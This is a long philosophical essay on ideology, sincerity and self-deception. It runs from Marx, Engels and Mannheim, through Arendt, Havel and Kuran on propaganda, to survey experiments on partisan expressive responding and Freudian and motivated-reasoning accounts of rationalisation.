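Marx thought that some defenders of the existing order were insincere. His 1873 *Afterword to the Second German Edition* of *Capital* describes the history of economics as a decline from honest inquiry into apologetics. He puts David Ricardo at the end of the honest period. Ricardo openly built his theory on the conflict between wages, profits and rent, but naively took that conflict for a law of nature. The economists of the 1820s still argued without prejudice, because other quarrels kept the struggle between workers and employers in the background. By 1830 the middle class had won political power in France and England. From then on, Marx says, economists asked whether a theorem was useful or dangerous to capital rather than whether it was true. He writes that "hired prize fighters" replaced disinterested inquirers, and that the "bad conscience" of the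 apologist replaced research.

Someone with a bad conscience has some idea of his motives, so these economists don't meet the condition in Engels's letter. They aren't necessarily liars either, because a man who asks only whether a theorem is useful may never form a view on whether it is true. That makes him more like Frankfurt's bullshitter. Marx infers their dishonesty from when they wrote and whom their work helped, and offers no evidence of what any of them privately thought. By that reasoning, he could accuse a sincere defender of capitalism of dishonesty as easily as a paid one. He also describes a group who, after the revolutions of 1848, wanted to be more than flatterers of the ruling classes and tried to reconcile economics with the workers' demands. He considers John Stuart Mill the best of them and calls the results shallow, but he does not accuse Mill of bad faith.

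Marx cared about the difference between being wrong and lying when his own reputation was at stake. *Marx and Mendacity* (Jay, 2015) describes how fiercely he defended his integrity when an anonymous accuser called him a liar in 1872.

Sincere belief and hypocrisy can also be stages in the history of a single doctrine. In *The German Ideology* (written 1845–46), Marx and Engels argue that a class rising to power presents its own interest as everyone's. This is partly true at first, because other classes also gain from the fall of the old rulers. As the ideas fit people's circumstances less and less, they decline into fine phrases, then into conscious illusion and deliberate hypocrisy, and people insist on them all the more. In another passage, which McCarney quotes, Marx and Engels write that large-scale industry destroys religion and morality where it can and turns them into "a palpable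 lie" where it cannot.

In the 1840s, Marx and Engels described some ideology as hypocritical, which Engels's 1893 definition rules out. The two uses can be reconciled if the earlier one classifies doctrines and the later one describes a person's thinking. A landowner might have believed in 1815 that the corn duty fed the nation, while his son, thirty years later, repeated the same argument knowing that it served only to protect rents. Both would be stating the same doctrine, but only the father's thinking would be ideological by Engels's definition. The sociologist Karl Mannheim and later theorists of propaganda took up this distinction between the believer and the cynic.

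### Falsity, function and origin

The philosopher Raymond Geuss distinguishes three grounds on which critics call a set of beliefs ideological (Leiter 2025, *How Are Ideologies False?*). The first is what the beliefs claim and how well founded they are. One of Geuss's examples is the false belief that what benefits one group benefits everybody. The second is the beliefs' function, which is to help justify domination without the people who hold them realising it. The third is the beliefs' origin, where people are wrong about why they accept them.

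Only the third ground is about motives. The landowner may be wrong that the duty protects the food supply, but he could have made that mistake by misreading the harvest figures. His belief may also help keep landowners in power without his wanting it to. Leiter mentions newscasters who call the poor "unfortunate", which implies that chance, rather than other people's decisions, made them poor. The word may well protect those decisions from criticism, but a newscaster could have picked it up from colleagues, with no motive of his own for preferring it.

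Geuss counts a belief as ideological in origin only if people accept it for motives they could not acknowledge. If they recognised these motives, they would be less strongly moved by them and would see that they had no reason to go on believing. Suppose the rationalising adviser discovers that the commission made him choose fund A, then reviews the fees and returns and still thinks the fund is good for his client. He was wrong about his motive, but he still sees reason to favour the fund, so his opinion was not ideological in Geuss's sense. It would have been ideological if he had found no remaining reason to favour the fund.

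This extra requirement guards against the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a belief just because of where it came from. Leiter similarly warns against rejecting a claim just because it serves someone's interests. During the COVID-19 pandemic, sceptics dismissed vaccines as a way for drug companies to make money. The companies may have made money, but the vaccines still greatly reduced deaths and hospital admissions.

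Leiter accepts that hidden motives play some part in Marx's theory but doubts that they were Marx's main concern. He thinks Marx mostly had two other mistakes in mind. One is mistaking a class's interest for everyone's. The other is mistaking an arrangement that people could change for a natural necessity, as Thomas Malthus did when he argued that helping the poor would only increase their numbers and leave them no better off. Marx called Malthus a "bought advocate", but whether Malthus believed his own argument makes little difference to Leiter's analysis. Someone could make either mistake with or without a hidden motive, or spread the mistaken idea without believing it.

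Leiter's reading fits Marx's remarks on economics well, but it fits the *Eighteenth Brumaire* less well, because Marx repeatedly contrasts people's actual motives with what they believe their motives to be. The French Revolution shows how the two readings can apply to different people in the same event. According to Leiter, the rising middle class had to persuade the peasants and urban workers who did the fighting that property rights and a somewhat wider vote would free everyone. These changes meant little to people without money or education. If Marx is right about the Roman costumes, the leaders were hiding their aims from themselves, while the peasants had no such aims to hide and were mistaken about who would benefit.

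Later writers mostly use "false consciousness" for the peasants' kind of mistake. *Ideology and Self-Emancipation* (Roberts, 2024) summarises the textbook version of the theory, in which the dominated have a material interest in overturning their society but a false consciousness of their interests. In Engels's letter, by contrast, the thinker is mistaken about what drives him. Like the client who believes his adviser, a worker who believes what the apologists tell him is not lying, and he is not deceiving himself unless some wish makes him believe it.

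A critic who says that workers are mistaken in this way must claim to know their interests better than they do. Leiter thinks such a mistake is possible on almost any view of what interests are, since people often want things they would not want if they were better informed. But he concedes that the Marxist critique depends on being right about the majority's real interests.

### Does an ideology have to be false?

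Leiter holds that every ideology contains some central false belief. McCarney denies this because he thinks Marx did not use the word "ideology" to mark ideas as false or badly founded. On McCarney's reading, ideas are ideological because of their role in class struggle, and they may be true or false, sincere or cynical.

McCarney has some good evidence from Marx's texts. In a preface of 1859, Marx describes ideology as supplying the weapons of every side in a social conflict, and he clearly thought that some sides had better ideas than others. The *Communist Manifesto* describes bourgeois ideologists who come to understand the whole course of history and join the workers. *The German Ideology* mentions the "ideological superstructure" of the workers themselves without suggesting that anything is wrong with it. Marx also treats Ricardo's economics as real science, although Ricardo took capitalism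 to be the natural and permanent way to produce things. McCarney concludes that the whole of Ricardo's system is both scientific and ideological, so it makes no sense to look for the point where the science stops.

The most quoted evidence on the other side is a sentence in *The German Ideology*. In the standard translation, people and their circumstances appear upside down in "all ideology", as in a camera obscura. McCarney objects that the German phrase, *in der ganzen Ideologie*, more naturally means "in the whole ideology", referring to the German philosophy that Marx and Engels were attacking. Marx often complained that Hegel had things upside down, putting ideas first and material life second. McCarney's objection is convincing, and if the sentence is about Hegel's followers, it cannot serve as a general definition of ideology.

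McCarney also argues that Marx would not have written so often of "ideological distortion" and "ideological deception" if ideology were distorted by definition, because the adjective would add nothing. This argument is weaker, since an adjective can specify the kind of distortion even when the noun already implies that something is wrong.

The letter to Mehring is the main obstacle to McCarney's reading, and he treats it as an aberration. He points out that the letter was private, and that six months later Engels asked another correspondent not to weigh his words too carefully. But that request concerned a different letter. In the letter to Mehring, Engels corrects a fault he finds in his own work, in Marx's and in Mehring's, and asks Mehring to attend to it in future. Engels seems to have meant what he wrote, though it doesn't follow that Marx would have agreed.

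McCarney also says that, within the framework Marx and Engels shared, ideology cannot be identified with self-deception or rationalisation. He is right that they differ, but they can occur together. Marx's revolutionaries in Roman dress deceived themselves and in doing so served a class. McCarney expects people to go on deceiving themselves and one another in a communist society, though their illusions would no longer be ideological because there would be no class conflict for them to serve.

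### How could a class interest shape a belief?

Engels admitted to Mehring that he and Marx had traced ideas back to economic facts without explaining how the facts produced the ideas. Critics have emphasised this gap. In the textbook version that Roberts summarises, ideology exists because it benefits the ruling class. Explaining something by its benefits makes sense when somebody intended them. A door has a lock because its owner wanted to keep burglars out. But if nobody set out to give landowners a belief that protects their rents, it is not obvious how the protection could explain the belief.

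*The Marxian Doctrine of “Ideology”*, a hostile essay in Mises Daily, objects that only individuals, not classes, think and act, and asks why any individual should put his class before himself.

The social theorist Jon Elster, who was far more sympathetic to Marx, made the objection more precise in "Belief, Bias and Ideology" (1982) and other writings. A belief may serve a class by accident, so the fact that it does so doesn't show that the class's interest explains it. To explain the belief by its benefits, one must show how those benefits help sustain or spread it. Elster also doubted that beliefs shaped by an interest generally serve that interest. The Montagne, for example, wanted the army's support and came to believe it had that support, but lost everything within a fortnight of parliament's opening.

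In *On Voluntary Servitude* (1996), the philosopher Michael Rosen raised a similar objection to the idea that unequal societies survive by producing the false beliefs they need. Natural selection explains how a useful trait can exist without anyone intending it. For example, a harmless fly looks like a wasp because birds ate more of the flies that didn't. Rosen finds no comparable process by which a society could come to have the beliefs that preserve it. He adds that people may submit to a government they see through because nobody can safely resist alone, in which case there is no false consciousness to explain.

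The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended Marx's theory of history, replied that one can have good grounds for a functional explanation before knowing the mechanism. Naturalists had reason to think that animals have many of their features because they are useful, long before Darwin explained how this came about. Cohen is right that not knowing the mechanism does not refute the explanation. But the naturalists had many cases that fitted the pattern, while a critic who calls a single doctrine ideological often has only the observation that it serves somebody's interests. Elster's demand for a mechanism is reasonable in such cases, and at least three mechanisms might meet it.

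One is selection. Suppose fifty economists disagree about the corn duty, and landowners own most of the newspapers. Each owner hires the economists whose articles he likes, so readers see mostly arguments in favour of the duty, even though every economist writes only what he believes. The landowners' rents help to pay for the newspapers, so the benefits of the belief help to spread it, as Elster requires. *The German Ideology* already contains the basic idea that the class controlling material production also controls the means of producing ideas. Selection explains why an opinion spreads, but not why anyone held it to begin with. The owners may also know exactly what they are doing, even if the economists do not.

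Motivated reasoning in individuals could account for some of the original opinions. Each landowner has rents and would like to think that they do the country good. He does not have to put his class before himself, which answers the question in the Mises Daily essay. He only has to judge the evidence as Kunda's heavy coffee drinkers judged the article about caffeine, and thousands of others in his position will independently do the same. This explanation works much less well for a labourer who pays more for his bread and still supports the duty. He may find it comforting to think that his country is fairly run, but then his motive is his own comfort, not the landowners' interest.

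The third possibility doesn't require a wish. People generalise from the life they know, and members of a class live similar lives. Marx describes this when he writes of deputies whose thinking doesn't go beyond the limits of the shopkeepers' lives. In the afterword to *Capital*, he says that German professors misread English and French economics because they interpreted it through the small trading world around them. Elster also recognised such errors, but pointed out that there is no reason to expect them to favour either the people who make them or the ruling class.

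A landowner who reasoned his way to the belief that suited him leaves something out when he explains why he supports the duty, and so does a professor who knew only small traders, though no desire misled him. But an economist who would have favoured the duty anyway, and whom a landowner hired for that reason, may be able to give a complete and accurate account of how he reached his view. His readers could check every step and still not learn why they are reading him rather than one of his opponents.

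## Do propagandists and their followers believe what they say?

Propaganda is communication that aims to move an audience to a political end. A landowner who buys a newspaper and fills it with articles in favour of the corn duty is therefore a propagandist. He could run the newspaper out of conviction, and his readers could repeat its articles without believing them. Neither case would fit a common view, that ideologists sincerely hold the ideas they spread whereas propagandists spread ideas they know to be false.

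### Mannheim's two conceptions of ideology

In *Ideology and Utopia* (1936), Karl Mannheim distinguished two senses in which people call an opponent's ideas ideological. In one, the particular conception, a critic doubts specific things the opponent says and suspects him of disguising facts that it would hurt him to admit. Mannheim says these distortions range from "conscious lies to half-conscious and unwitting disguises", so ideology in this sense includes lying. A critic who dismisses a landowner's harvest figures as ideological leaves open whether the landowner invented them or persuaded himself that the years he chose were typical.

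Mannheim could group liars with self-deceivers because a critic can answer both in the same way. The critic attributes the false claim to the speaker's interests and refutes it using standards of evidence that, Mannheim says, both sides still share. If the parish records contradict the landowner's figures, the figures are wrong whether or not he believed them.

Mannheim's total conception of ideology concerns a group's whole way of thinking. *A New Concept of Ideology* (1930), a critical essay on Mannheim, summarises the particular suspicion as one about the contents of an opponent's thought and not its form. For example, a landowner may see an estate as something his family holds in trust for the people who live on it, while a manufacturer sees it as capital that should earn the best return. They could agree on every harvest figure and still disagree about what the owner owes those people.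 Mannheim explains such differences by social position, "without any reference to motivations". Similarly, Marx's German professors understood foreign economics through the small trading world around them. A person can lie about a harvest, but seeing the world from a certain social position is not a lie, and it needn't be self-deception either.

### Liars who come to believe themselves

A propagandist who starts out lying may come to believe what he says. Hannah Arendt makes this argument in "Lying in Politics" (The New York Review of Books, November 1971), an essay on the Pentagon Papers, a leaked Defense Department history of American decisions on Vietnam. She retells a medieval story in which a sentry sounds a false alarm as a joke. After everyone else has rushed to the walls, he follows to defend the town against the enemies he invented. Arendt concludes that the more people a liar convinces,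 the more likely he is to believe his own lies.

The story need not involve self-deception. A sentry who sees the whole town running to the walls has some reason to wonder whether someone else has spotted a real enemy, but he forgets that the others are running because of him. Similarly, a propagandist who plants a rumour and later hears it from six people may think he has six witnesses. He could make that mistake without wanting the rumour to be true, although wanting it to be true would make the mistake easier.

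Arendt thought that the officials who planned the Vietnam war went through the process in reverse. She says they started by deceiving themselves, especially about how easily they could win people's minds, and so assumed that the public would believe them. But people in a free country could find out much of the truth, so the officials never had a convinced public whose belief they could come to share.

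Arendt's best evidence concerns the domino theory, which held that if South Vietnam became communist, its neighbours would too. In 1964 the CIA told President Johnson that probably no country in the area, except perhaps Cambodia, would quickly follow. The Pentagon's historians found that only the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Walt Rostow and General Taylor seemed to accept the theory literally. But other officials used it as a premise in their planning as well as in public statements. Someone who was only lying to the public would have no reason to rely on the lie in private. However, officials also write memos to persuade one another, and Arendt herself says that the planners had to win over committed cold warriors, so some planners may have been misleading their colleagues rather than themselves.

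The papers also show a gap between public reasons and private motives. In 1965 the Defense Department official John McNaughton weighted the American aims in Vietnam as 70 per cent avoiding a humiliating defeat, 20 per cent keeping the territory out of Chinese hands, and 10 per cent giving the South Vietnamese a better and freer life. In public, the government said it wanted the South Vietnamese to determine their own future. An official who shared McNaughton's priorities but mentioned only the public aim would be a concealer, like the adviser who doesn't mention his commission.

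Arendt doubted that self-deception fully explained the planners she called "problem-solvers". She argued that a person must still distinguish truth from falsehood to deceive himself, and she thought these men had stopped doing so. They trusted their calculations even when the predicted results never came. Their thinking sounds like Frankfurt's bullshitting, except that the problem-solvers were sure they were right.

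### Sincere propaganda

The philosopher Jason Stanley, in *How Propaganda Works* (2015), argues that propaganda does not have to be false or insincere. In one of his examples, a non-Muslim politician in the United States says, "There are Muslims among us." The statement is true, but it works as a warning that Muslims are dangerous. Many Nazi propagandists who described Jews as a threat to public health seem to have believed it, and a poster making that claim would still be propaganda if its author believed it.

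Stanley is most concerned with what he calls undermining propaganda, which is presented as serving an ideal but tends to erode it. For example, an official might defend a new voting rule in the name of fair elections, although the rule would mainly keep eligible citizens from voting. The official may not see the conflict because he has always assumed that people in certain districts cheat. In Stanley's terms, this assumption is part of a flawed ideology. His defense of the rule would be undermining propaganda whether or not he knew what the rule would do.

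One objection is that this definition counts an honest but mistaken campaigner as a propagandist, a word that usually implies bad faith. Stanley can reply that the speech does the same damage to elections whether or not the speaker believes it. That is a good reason to classify speeches by their effects, but the speaker's beliefs still matter, because showing the official evidence about who actually cheats could change his mind if he is mistaken but would be pointless if he already knew.

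### Repeating what one does not believe

The audience may not believe propaganda either. Goldbard quotes a 1973 television interview in which Arendt said that if everyone always lies to you, the result is that nobody believes anything, not that you believe the lies. A government can still get people to repeat claims they don't believe, as the playwright Václav Havel explained in "The Power of the Powerless" (1978), an essay about communist Czechoslovakia.

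Havel describes a greengrocer who puts a sign saying "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window. He has hardly thought about what it means. He displays it because head office sent it, everyone else displays one, and he could get into trouble if he refused. Havel thinks the sign really means that the greengrocer is obedient and wants to be left in peace. Since passers-by understand this, he is not deceiving them about his enthusiasm for the workers of the world, and he is probably not asserting the slogan at all.

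The greengrocer may have no illusions about the slogan and still deceive himself about why he displayed it. Havel points out that the greengrocer would be ashamed to display a sign saying "I am afraid and therefore unquestioningly obedient", although it would be true. The official slogan lets him hide from himself that he acted out of fear, because he can ask what is wrong with the workers of the world uniting.

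In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. People who do this know what they really think, but they mislead others, who may then overestimate how many people support the government and keep quiet too.

Kuran's 1991 article "Now Out of Never" shows how such a situation can suddenly collapse. In his example, each of ten people will openly oppose the government once a certain percentage of the population already does. Their thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100. The first person protests, but he is only 10 per cent of the population, so nobody joins him. If the second person's threshold falls from 20 to 10, he joins, which makes 20 per cent. That brings in the third person, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting, without anyone else having had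 to change their private opinion.

Kuran used this model to explain why the fall of the east European communist governments in 1989 surprised almost everyone. The model is hard to test because thresholds are private, and once a government falls, people have good reason to claim that they always opposed it. Some sincere supporters may even come to remember having opposed it.

The philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, in *Critique of Cynical Reason* (1983), argued that people in modern societies often see through official ideas and go on living by them anyway. He called this cynicism "enlightened false consciousness". The phrase sounds contradictory if false consciousness means, as it did for Engels, not knowing one's real motives. A cynic may already know his motives, in which case a critic who exposes them tells him nothing new.

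In *The Sublime Object of Ideology* (1989), Slavoj Žižek tried to defend the idea of ideology by arguing that the illusion lies in what people do, not in what they think. His main example is money. People know that a banknote has value only because of social relations, but they use it as if the value belonged to the paper itself. The example is unconvincing, because a shopper who accepts a banknote because the baker will take it tomorrow is acting on a true belief about the baker. For the illusion to lie in the action, the action would have to depend on something false to make sense. The greengrocer's obedience makes sense without any false belief, because he could get into trouble if he disobeyed.

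### Two photographs

Americans who answer political surveys face no such danger, but they may also say things they don't believe. Republicans and Democrats often disagree about plain facts, such as whether unemployment has risen. They may believe different things, or they may be using the question to support their side. Researchers call the second behavior expressive responding (PsyPost, *Expressive responding*, 2024).

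The political scientists Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks tested this in January 2017, just after Donald Trump's inauguration, when his press secretary was insisting that the crowd had been large. They showed nearly 1,400 adults two unlabelled photographs, one of Trump's inauguration and one of Barack Obama's in 2009, which had a visibly much larger crowd. They asked half the participants which photograph showed which inauguration. About 40 per cent of Trump voters answered wrongly, compared with 8 per cent of those who voted for his opponent, Hillary Clinton. Many of these Trump voters could have been sincere, because someone who had never seen the photographs might assume that the larger crowd was Trump's.

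The other half only had to say which photograph had more people in it. Although the answer was visible, 15 per cent of Trump voters chose the emptier picture, compared with 2 per cent of Clinton voters and 3 per cent of people who hadn't voted. Carelessness cannot explain the difference unless Trump voters were much more careless than everyone else. Some of those who chose the emptier picture had probably recognised the photographs and decided to support their side. If so, they told researchers something they believed was false, and the researchers could see that it was false. Stokke could call that a bald-faced lie, like Pentangeli's denial. But 85 per cent of Trump voters did not choose the emptier picture, and people can rarely answer a political question just by looking.

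### Paying for the truth

When people can't see the answer in front of them, researchers can pay them to get it right. In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) asked representative samples of Americans about economic facts such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. In 2004, 618 people completed a survey, and some could earn a dollar for each correct answer. In 2008, 1,511 people completed a second survey, in which the payment was two dollars.

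Without payment, 39.6 per cent of partisans' answers were wrong in a way that suited their party, and 28.1 per cent were wrong in a way that did not. Payment reduced the difference from 11.5 percentage points to 6.1. In 2008, Prior and colleagues also told one unpaid group that it was really important to answer as accurately as they could, which reduced the difference about as much.

| Answers in 2008 (per cent) | No incentive | Appeal for accuracy | Payment |
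|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, suiting own party | 38.3 | 34.9 | 34.1 |
| Correct | 33.2 | 33.5 | 35.7 |
| Wrong, not suiting own party | 28.4 | 31.6 | 30.3 |

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) found an even larger effect in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*. Prior and colleagues report that, in this study, paying participants for correct answers reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by slightly more than half, and also paying them for admitting that they didn't know reduced it further. Bullock and colleagues conclude that the apparent gulf in beliefs may be "more illusory than real".

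Payment can change partisans' answers even if the unpaid partisans were not lying, because many people have no belief about the unemployment rate until somebody asks. Bullock and Lenz, in *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (2019), note that political scientists widely accept that people construct many of their answers on the spot. A Democrat under a Republican president might reason that Republicans are bad for jobs, so unemployment must be high. If offered two dollars, she might think harder and remember a news report. Both answers could be sincere. Similarly, someone who stops searching once he recalls a flattering figure, as the motivated reasoner did when fund A was ahead, might continue if he were paid to.

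The figures for the accuracy appeal support this explanation. If the unpaid partisans had known the correct answers and hidden them, the appeal should have produced more correct answers, but it hardly raised their number. The share of wrong answers that did not suit the person's party increased instead, which suggests that people made different guesses. However, the appeal could also have led some of them to reveal sincere but mistaken beliefs, and the groups were small enough that chance may have played a part.

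Some of the evidence does point towards hidden knowledge. Payments and appeals changed the answers of people who knew a lot about politics, but made no difference to those who knew little. Well-informed people are more likely to have known the facts all along, but they are also better at working out an answer when they try, so this doesn't settle the matter. Prior and colleagues allow for both possibilities, writing that some partisans root for their team "deliberately or not".

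Paying people for correct answers can even make their answers less sincere. Suppose a man believes that the government falsifies its unemployment figures. Unpaid, he tells the interviewer what he thinks the real rate is, but if he is paid for a correct answer, he gives the official figure because he expects the researcher to mark it correct. Payment brings his answer closer to other people's, but he no longer says what he believes.

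Northwestern IPR's *How Does Partisanship Shape Voters’ Perception of the Facts?* quotes Bullock as saying in an interview that the partisan gap "collapses" when people get even slight encouragement to admit ignorance. Someone who then answers "don't know" was probably already aware of his uncertainty. Without that encouragement, he might have named a figure that flattered his party. He would then have sounded surer than he was, but he would not have been denying something he knew.

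Even a partisan who sincerely gives up a false belief may not change his politics. Malka and Adelman, in *Expressive Survey Responding*, argue that the beliefs people report often serve as "flexible and interchangeable" justifications for a largely stable allegiance. A Republican who credits his president with lowering unemployment might praise the stock market instead once he learns that unemployment has risen. He could believe each claim when he makes it, but neither is why he supports the president. Econlib (2013) argues that real elections resemble the unpaid surveys, because a single vote is so unlikely to decide the result that biased voters lose almost nothing by being wrong.

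### Betting on a stolen election

After Trump lost the November 2020 presidential election, many Republicans told pollsters that he had lost because of fraud. In *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, Graham and Yair (2022) tested whether they believed this, using four online surveys with almost 14,000 responses in total. Asking people to answer honestly made no detectable difference to their answers. Letting Republicans first express their disappointment in another way, by saying that Joe Biden's election was the wrong decision for the country, made no detectable difference either.

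They also used a list experiment, in which nobody has to reveal an opinion about any single statement. One group saw four statements about the election and reported only how many they agreed with. Another group saw the same four plus the claim that Biden won only because of fraud. The difference between the two averages estimates the share of people who agree with the extra claim. Among Republicans, the estimate was 52.7 per cent, compared with 55.0 per cent who agreed when asked directly. This suggests little pretence, but the margin of error was about ten points either way.

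Secrecy of this kind matters if people fear what others will think. Election Law Blog reports research by Elizabeth Connors, who found that people who genuinely believed in the fraud were pressing fellow Republicans to say they believed it too, much as Kuran describes. The list experiment does not contradict her finding, because people who agree with their neighbours to keep the peace may feel free to disagree in an online survey.

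Graham and Yair offered Republicans bets on the future, because if they had paid for correct answers, a Republican who distrusted the researchers might have said whatever he thought they believed. In late November 2020, Trump's allies were predicting that evidence of fraud would keep him in office. Among some 930 Republicans, 26.6 per cent predicted that he would be president on 21 January. The participants then chose a ticket for a $100 prize draw that would pay out only if their candidate was president that day, and 20.9 per cent chose Trump. About a fifth of those who predicted he would be president therefore seem not to have meant it.

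In July 2021, when supporters were predicting that Trump would return to office by the end of August, Graham and Yair randomly assigned people either to predict whether he would or to choose a ticket for a $500 draw. Among Republicans, 14.9 per cent of those who only made a prediction said he would return, and 14.5 per cent of those who chose a ticket bet on it, so there was almost no sign that they were pretending to believe it.

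A bet is a better test than asking people to be honest, because it shows whether a belief guides what they do. If Audi is right that self-deceivers avow comforting claims without believing them, some might sincerely predict Trump's return and still bet against it. But the bets were small. With about a thousand people in the first draw and nearly five thousand in the second, a ticket was worth roughly ten cents on average, and a loyal supporter might give that up to stand by his candidate. The bets were also about Trump's return rather than the fraud, and a person could be sure there had been fraud and still doubt that any court would act on it.

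Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Northwestern CCPP's *Do People Really Believe the Election Falsehoods They Share?* describes a study in which Erik Nisbet, Kelly Garrett and Robert Bond surveyed the same Americans eight times during and after the 2020 election. The surveys included false claims that the researchers had made up, some critical of the participant's own party and some critical of the other party. If people were just supporting their side, they should have professed more belief in the claims about their opponents, but belief in the two kinds tended to be similar.

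In *Expressive Responding and Belief in 2020 Election Fraud* (2024), Graham and Yair conclude, as they did in their working paper, that nearly everyone who endorsed the fraud claim appeared to believe it. But only about half of these believers were confident. The rest found the claim plausible without being deeply convinced, so they could sincerely tell a pollster that the election was probably stolen, but not that it certainly was.

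## How does rationalisation work?

In 1908, the British doctor Ernest Jones read a paper called "Rationalisation in Every-Day Life" at the first psychoanalytic congress, in Salzburg. He wanted to explain how people come to believe they acted for reasons that did not motivate them. For example, a partisan may believe he supports his party because of the unemployment figures when his actual motive is loyalty. Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, wrote in *To Ernest Jones on the occasion of his fiftieth birthday* (1929) that the field owed Jones both the concept and the word.

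### What Jones thought people conceal

In the version he revised for *Papers on Psycho-Analysis* (1913), Jones argues that most of a normal person's mental processes have sources the person does not suspect. On his view, people conceal a feeling from themselves, and the more strongly they would resist admitting it, the more elaborate the concealment.

Sometimes a person overlooks the real causes of an act by treating it as too obvious to need explaining. If you ask a man out for a stroll why he turned down a particular street, he will probably say that he just decided to, although small influences he didn't notice may have sent him that way. In other cases, people give a false explanation. Jones thinks they do this because everyone feels that, as a rational creature, he must be able to give a connected and logical account of himself. Jones first reserved the word "rationalisation" for explanations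 aimed mainly at the opinion of one's circle, and called those that people make for their own benefit "evasions". But he could find no sharp line between the two and suggested using "rationalisation" for both.

Jones's example of an evasion is a man who grows up among Baptists. The man dislikes believing something merely because everyone around him does, so he examines the arguments and finds the evidence for the Baptist view overwhelming. He would be offended to hear that he believes because his father did. A man who grew up among Catholics hears the same arguments and scorns them. Jones infers that upbringing works indirectly, by making the arguments for a belief seem more reasonable.

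Jones's other main example comes from medicine. For centuries, doctors treated hysteria with foul-smelling drugs such as valerian, because they thought the womb wandered about the body and that the smell would drive it back into place. Doctors in Jones's time no longer believed this but still prescribed valerian, and they taught their students that it was an "antispasmodic". They often gave it in a sugar coating, which disguised the unpleasantness their predecessors had relied on.

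The Baptist and the doctors follow custom and can't accept that they have no better reason. They need not have a shameful desire to hide. Freud's theory adds such a desire, one that the person could not bear to acknowledge.

### From a forbidden wish to a respectable reason

Suppose a man envies his younger brother and would like to see him fail. He thinks of himself as a loving brother, so he finds the wish unacceptable. Freud held that the mind handles such a conflict by repressing the wish, which keeps it out of consciousness without destroying it. According to Jones, the energy of the repressed wish passes into other aims. The man may then express the wish in a way he can tolerate. When his brother shows him a job application, he criticises it so severely that the brother never sends it. If someone asks why he was so harsh, he says that he wanted to spare his brother a humiliating rejection,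 a respectable motive that he believes was his own.

Nobody can observe a repressed wish directly, but a hypnotist can plant a motive and watch what follows. Freud's "Some Elementary Lessons in Psycho-Analysis", written in 1938, describes a doctor who hypnotises a hospital patient and tells him to hold an open umbrella over the doctor's head when the doctor next enters the ward. After the patient wakes, the doctor leaves and returns, and the patient carries out the instruction. The onlookers know why he is doing it, but the patient does not. When the doctor asks him what he is doing, he is embarrassed and makes a lame excuse about the rain outside.

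If the patient wasn't just playing along to please the doctor, the case shows that someone can act on a motive he is unaware of and then improvise a reason. But it supports only the last part of Freud's account. The patient had no forbidden wish to hold an umbrella over anyone, and he forgot the instruction because of the hypnosis, not because he couldn't bear to remember it.

### Must the censor know what it hides?

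Freud wrote of a censorship that keeps certain wishes out of consciousness. In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre objected that a censor could not do this without knowing what it was hiding. When an analyst gets close to the truth, the patient may refuse to speak, give fanciful accounts of his dreams, or break off the sessions, and Sartre asked which part of the patient is resisting. He argued that it cannot be the conscious patient, who does not know that the analyst is getting close, or the repressed wish, which is trying to get out. That leaves the censor, which must recognise the wish in order to block it, yet remain unaware of doing so. Sartre concluded that Freud had explained self-deception by putting another self-deceiver inside the patient.

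Psychoanalysts can reply that the censor is not a person. Freud warned in his *Introductory Lectures* against picturing it as a little man in the brain. By 1923 he also held that the ego, which carries out the repression, is partly unconscious, so resistance can come from the ego without the patient being aware of it. In 1926 he proposed that slight anxiety acts as a signal that sets off repression. On this model, the envious man feels uneasy whenever a thought leads towards his envy, so he turns to something else and the unease fades, without his ever needing to identify what he is avoiding.

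This reply works well for simple avoidance, because a person can learn to avoid a subject without knowing what is wrong with it. It might also account for the man's excuse, if he discards each explanation that makes him uneasy and keeps the first one that doesn't. It is less convincing for a patient who keeps adjusting his story to fit an analyst's questions, since he seems to need some idea of where the questions are leading.

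### Can a patient's agreement confirm the motive?

Suppose the analyst suggests to the man that he envies his brother, and the man agrees after some weeks. Adolf Grünbaum, a philosopher of science, argued in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984) that such agreement proves little, because the analyst may have produced it by suggestion. A patient depends on his analyst, may want to please him, and soon learns which answers interest the analyst.

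Freud knew that a patient might accept an interpretation only because the analyst had suggested it. He argued that an interpretation resolves a patient's conflicts only if it tallies with something real in the patient, so a successful cure is evidence against this. Grünbaum called this reasoning the Tally Argument. It assumes that neurotic patients cannot recover without correct insight into their unconscious conflicts, but Grünbaum pointed out that some recover after other treatments or without any treatment.

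In 1937, Freud conceded that a patient's "yes" to an interpretation is weak evidence by itself, and he put more weight on indirect signs, such as new memories that surface afterwards. Grünbaum thought that suggestion could contaminate these as well. A patient's "no" doesn't help either if the analyst expects it. Jones says that when someone treats a belief as too obvious to investigate and resists investigation, we are right to suspect that its origin is hidden from him. But a man who is wrongly told that he envies his brother would also object.

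The umbrella case avoids this difficulty because the doctor gave the instruction himself and doesn't need the patient to confirm it. An analyst has no such independent record of his patient's motives. Grünbaum thought Freud's theory could be tested, but mainly with evidence from outside the consulting room.

### A wanted conclusion and a good enough case

A person can also rationalise without repressing anything. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes between wanting to be accurate and wanting a particular conclusion. People who want to be accurate use the ways of thinking they consider most appropriate, while people who want a particular conclusion use those most likely to produce it. But even the second group reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that they think would persuade an impartial observer. They don't notice how selectively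 they built the case, so it seems impartial to them.

An experiment by Kunda and Rasyan Sanitioso shows this limit. Some students heard that introversion helps people succeed, while others heard that extraversion does. The first group described themselves as less extraverted than the second did, but still as extraverts. Presumably they could remember some times when they had acted introverted, but not enough to conclude that they were introverts.

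Rationalisation usually starts with a biased search for supporting evidence. The students could search their memories for times they had shown the trait they wanted, and most people have behaved in enough different ways to find some.

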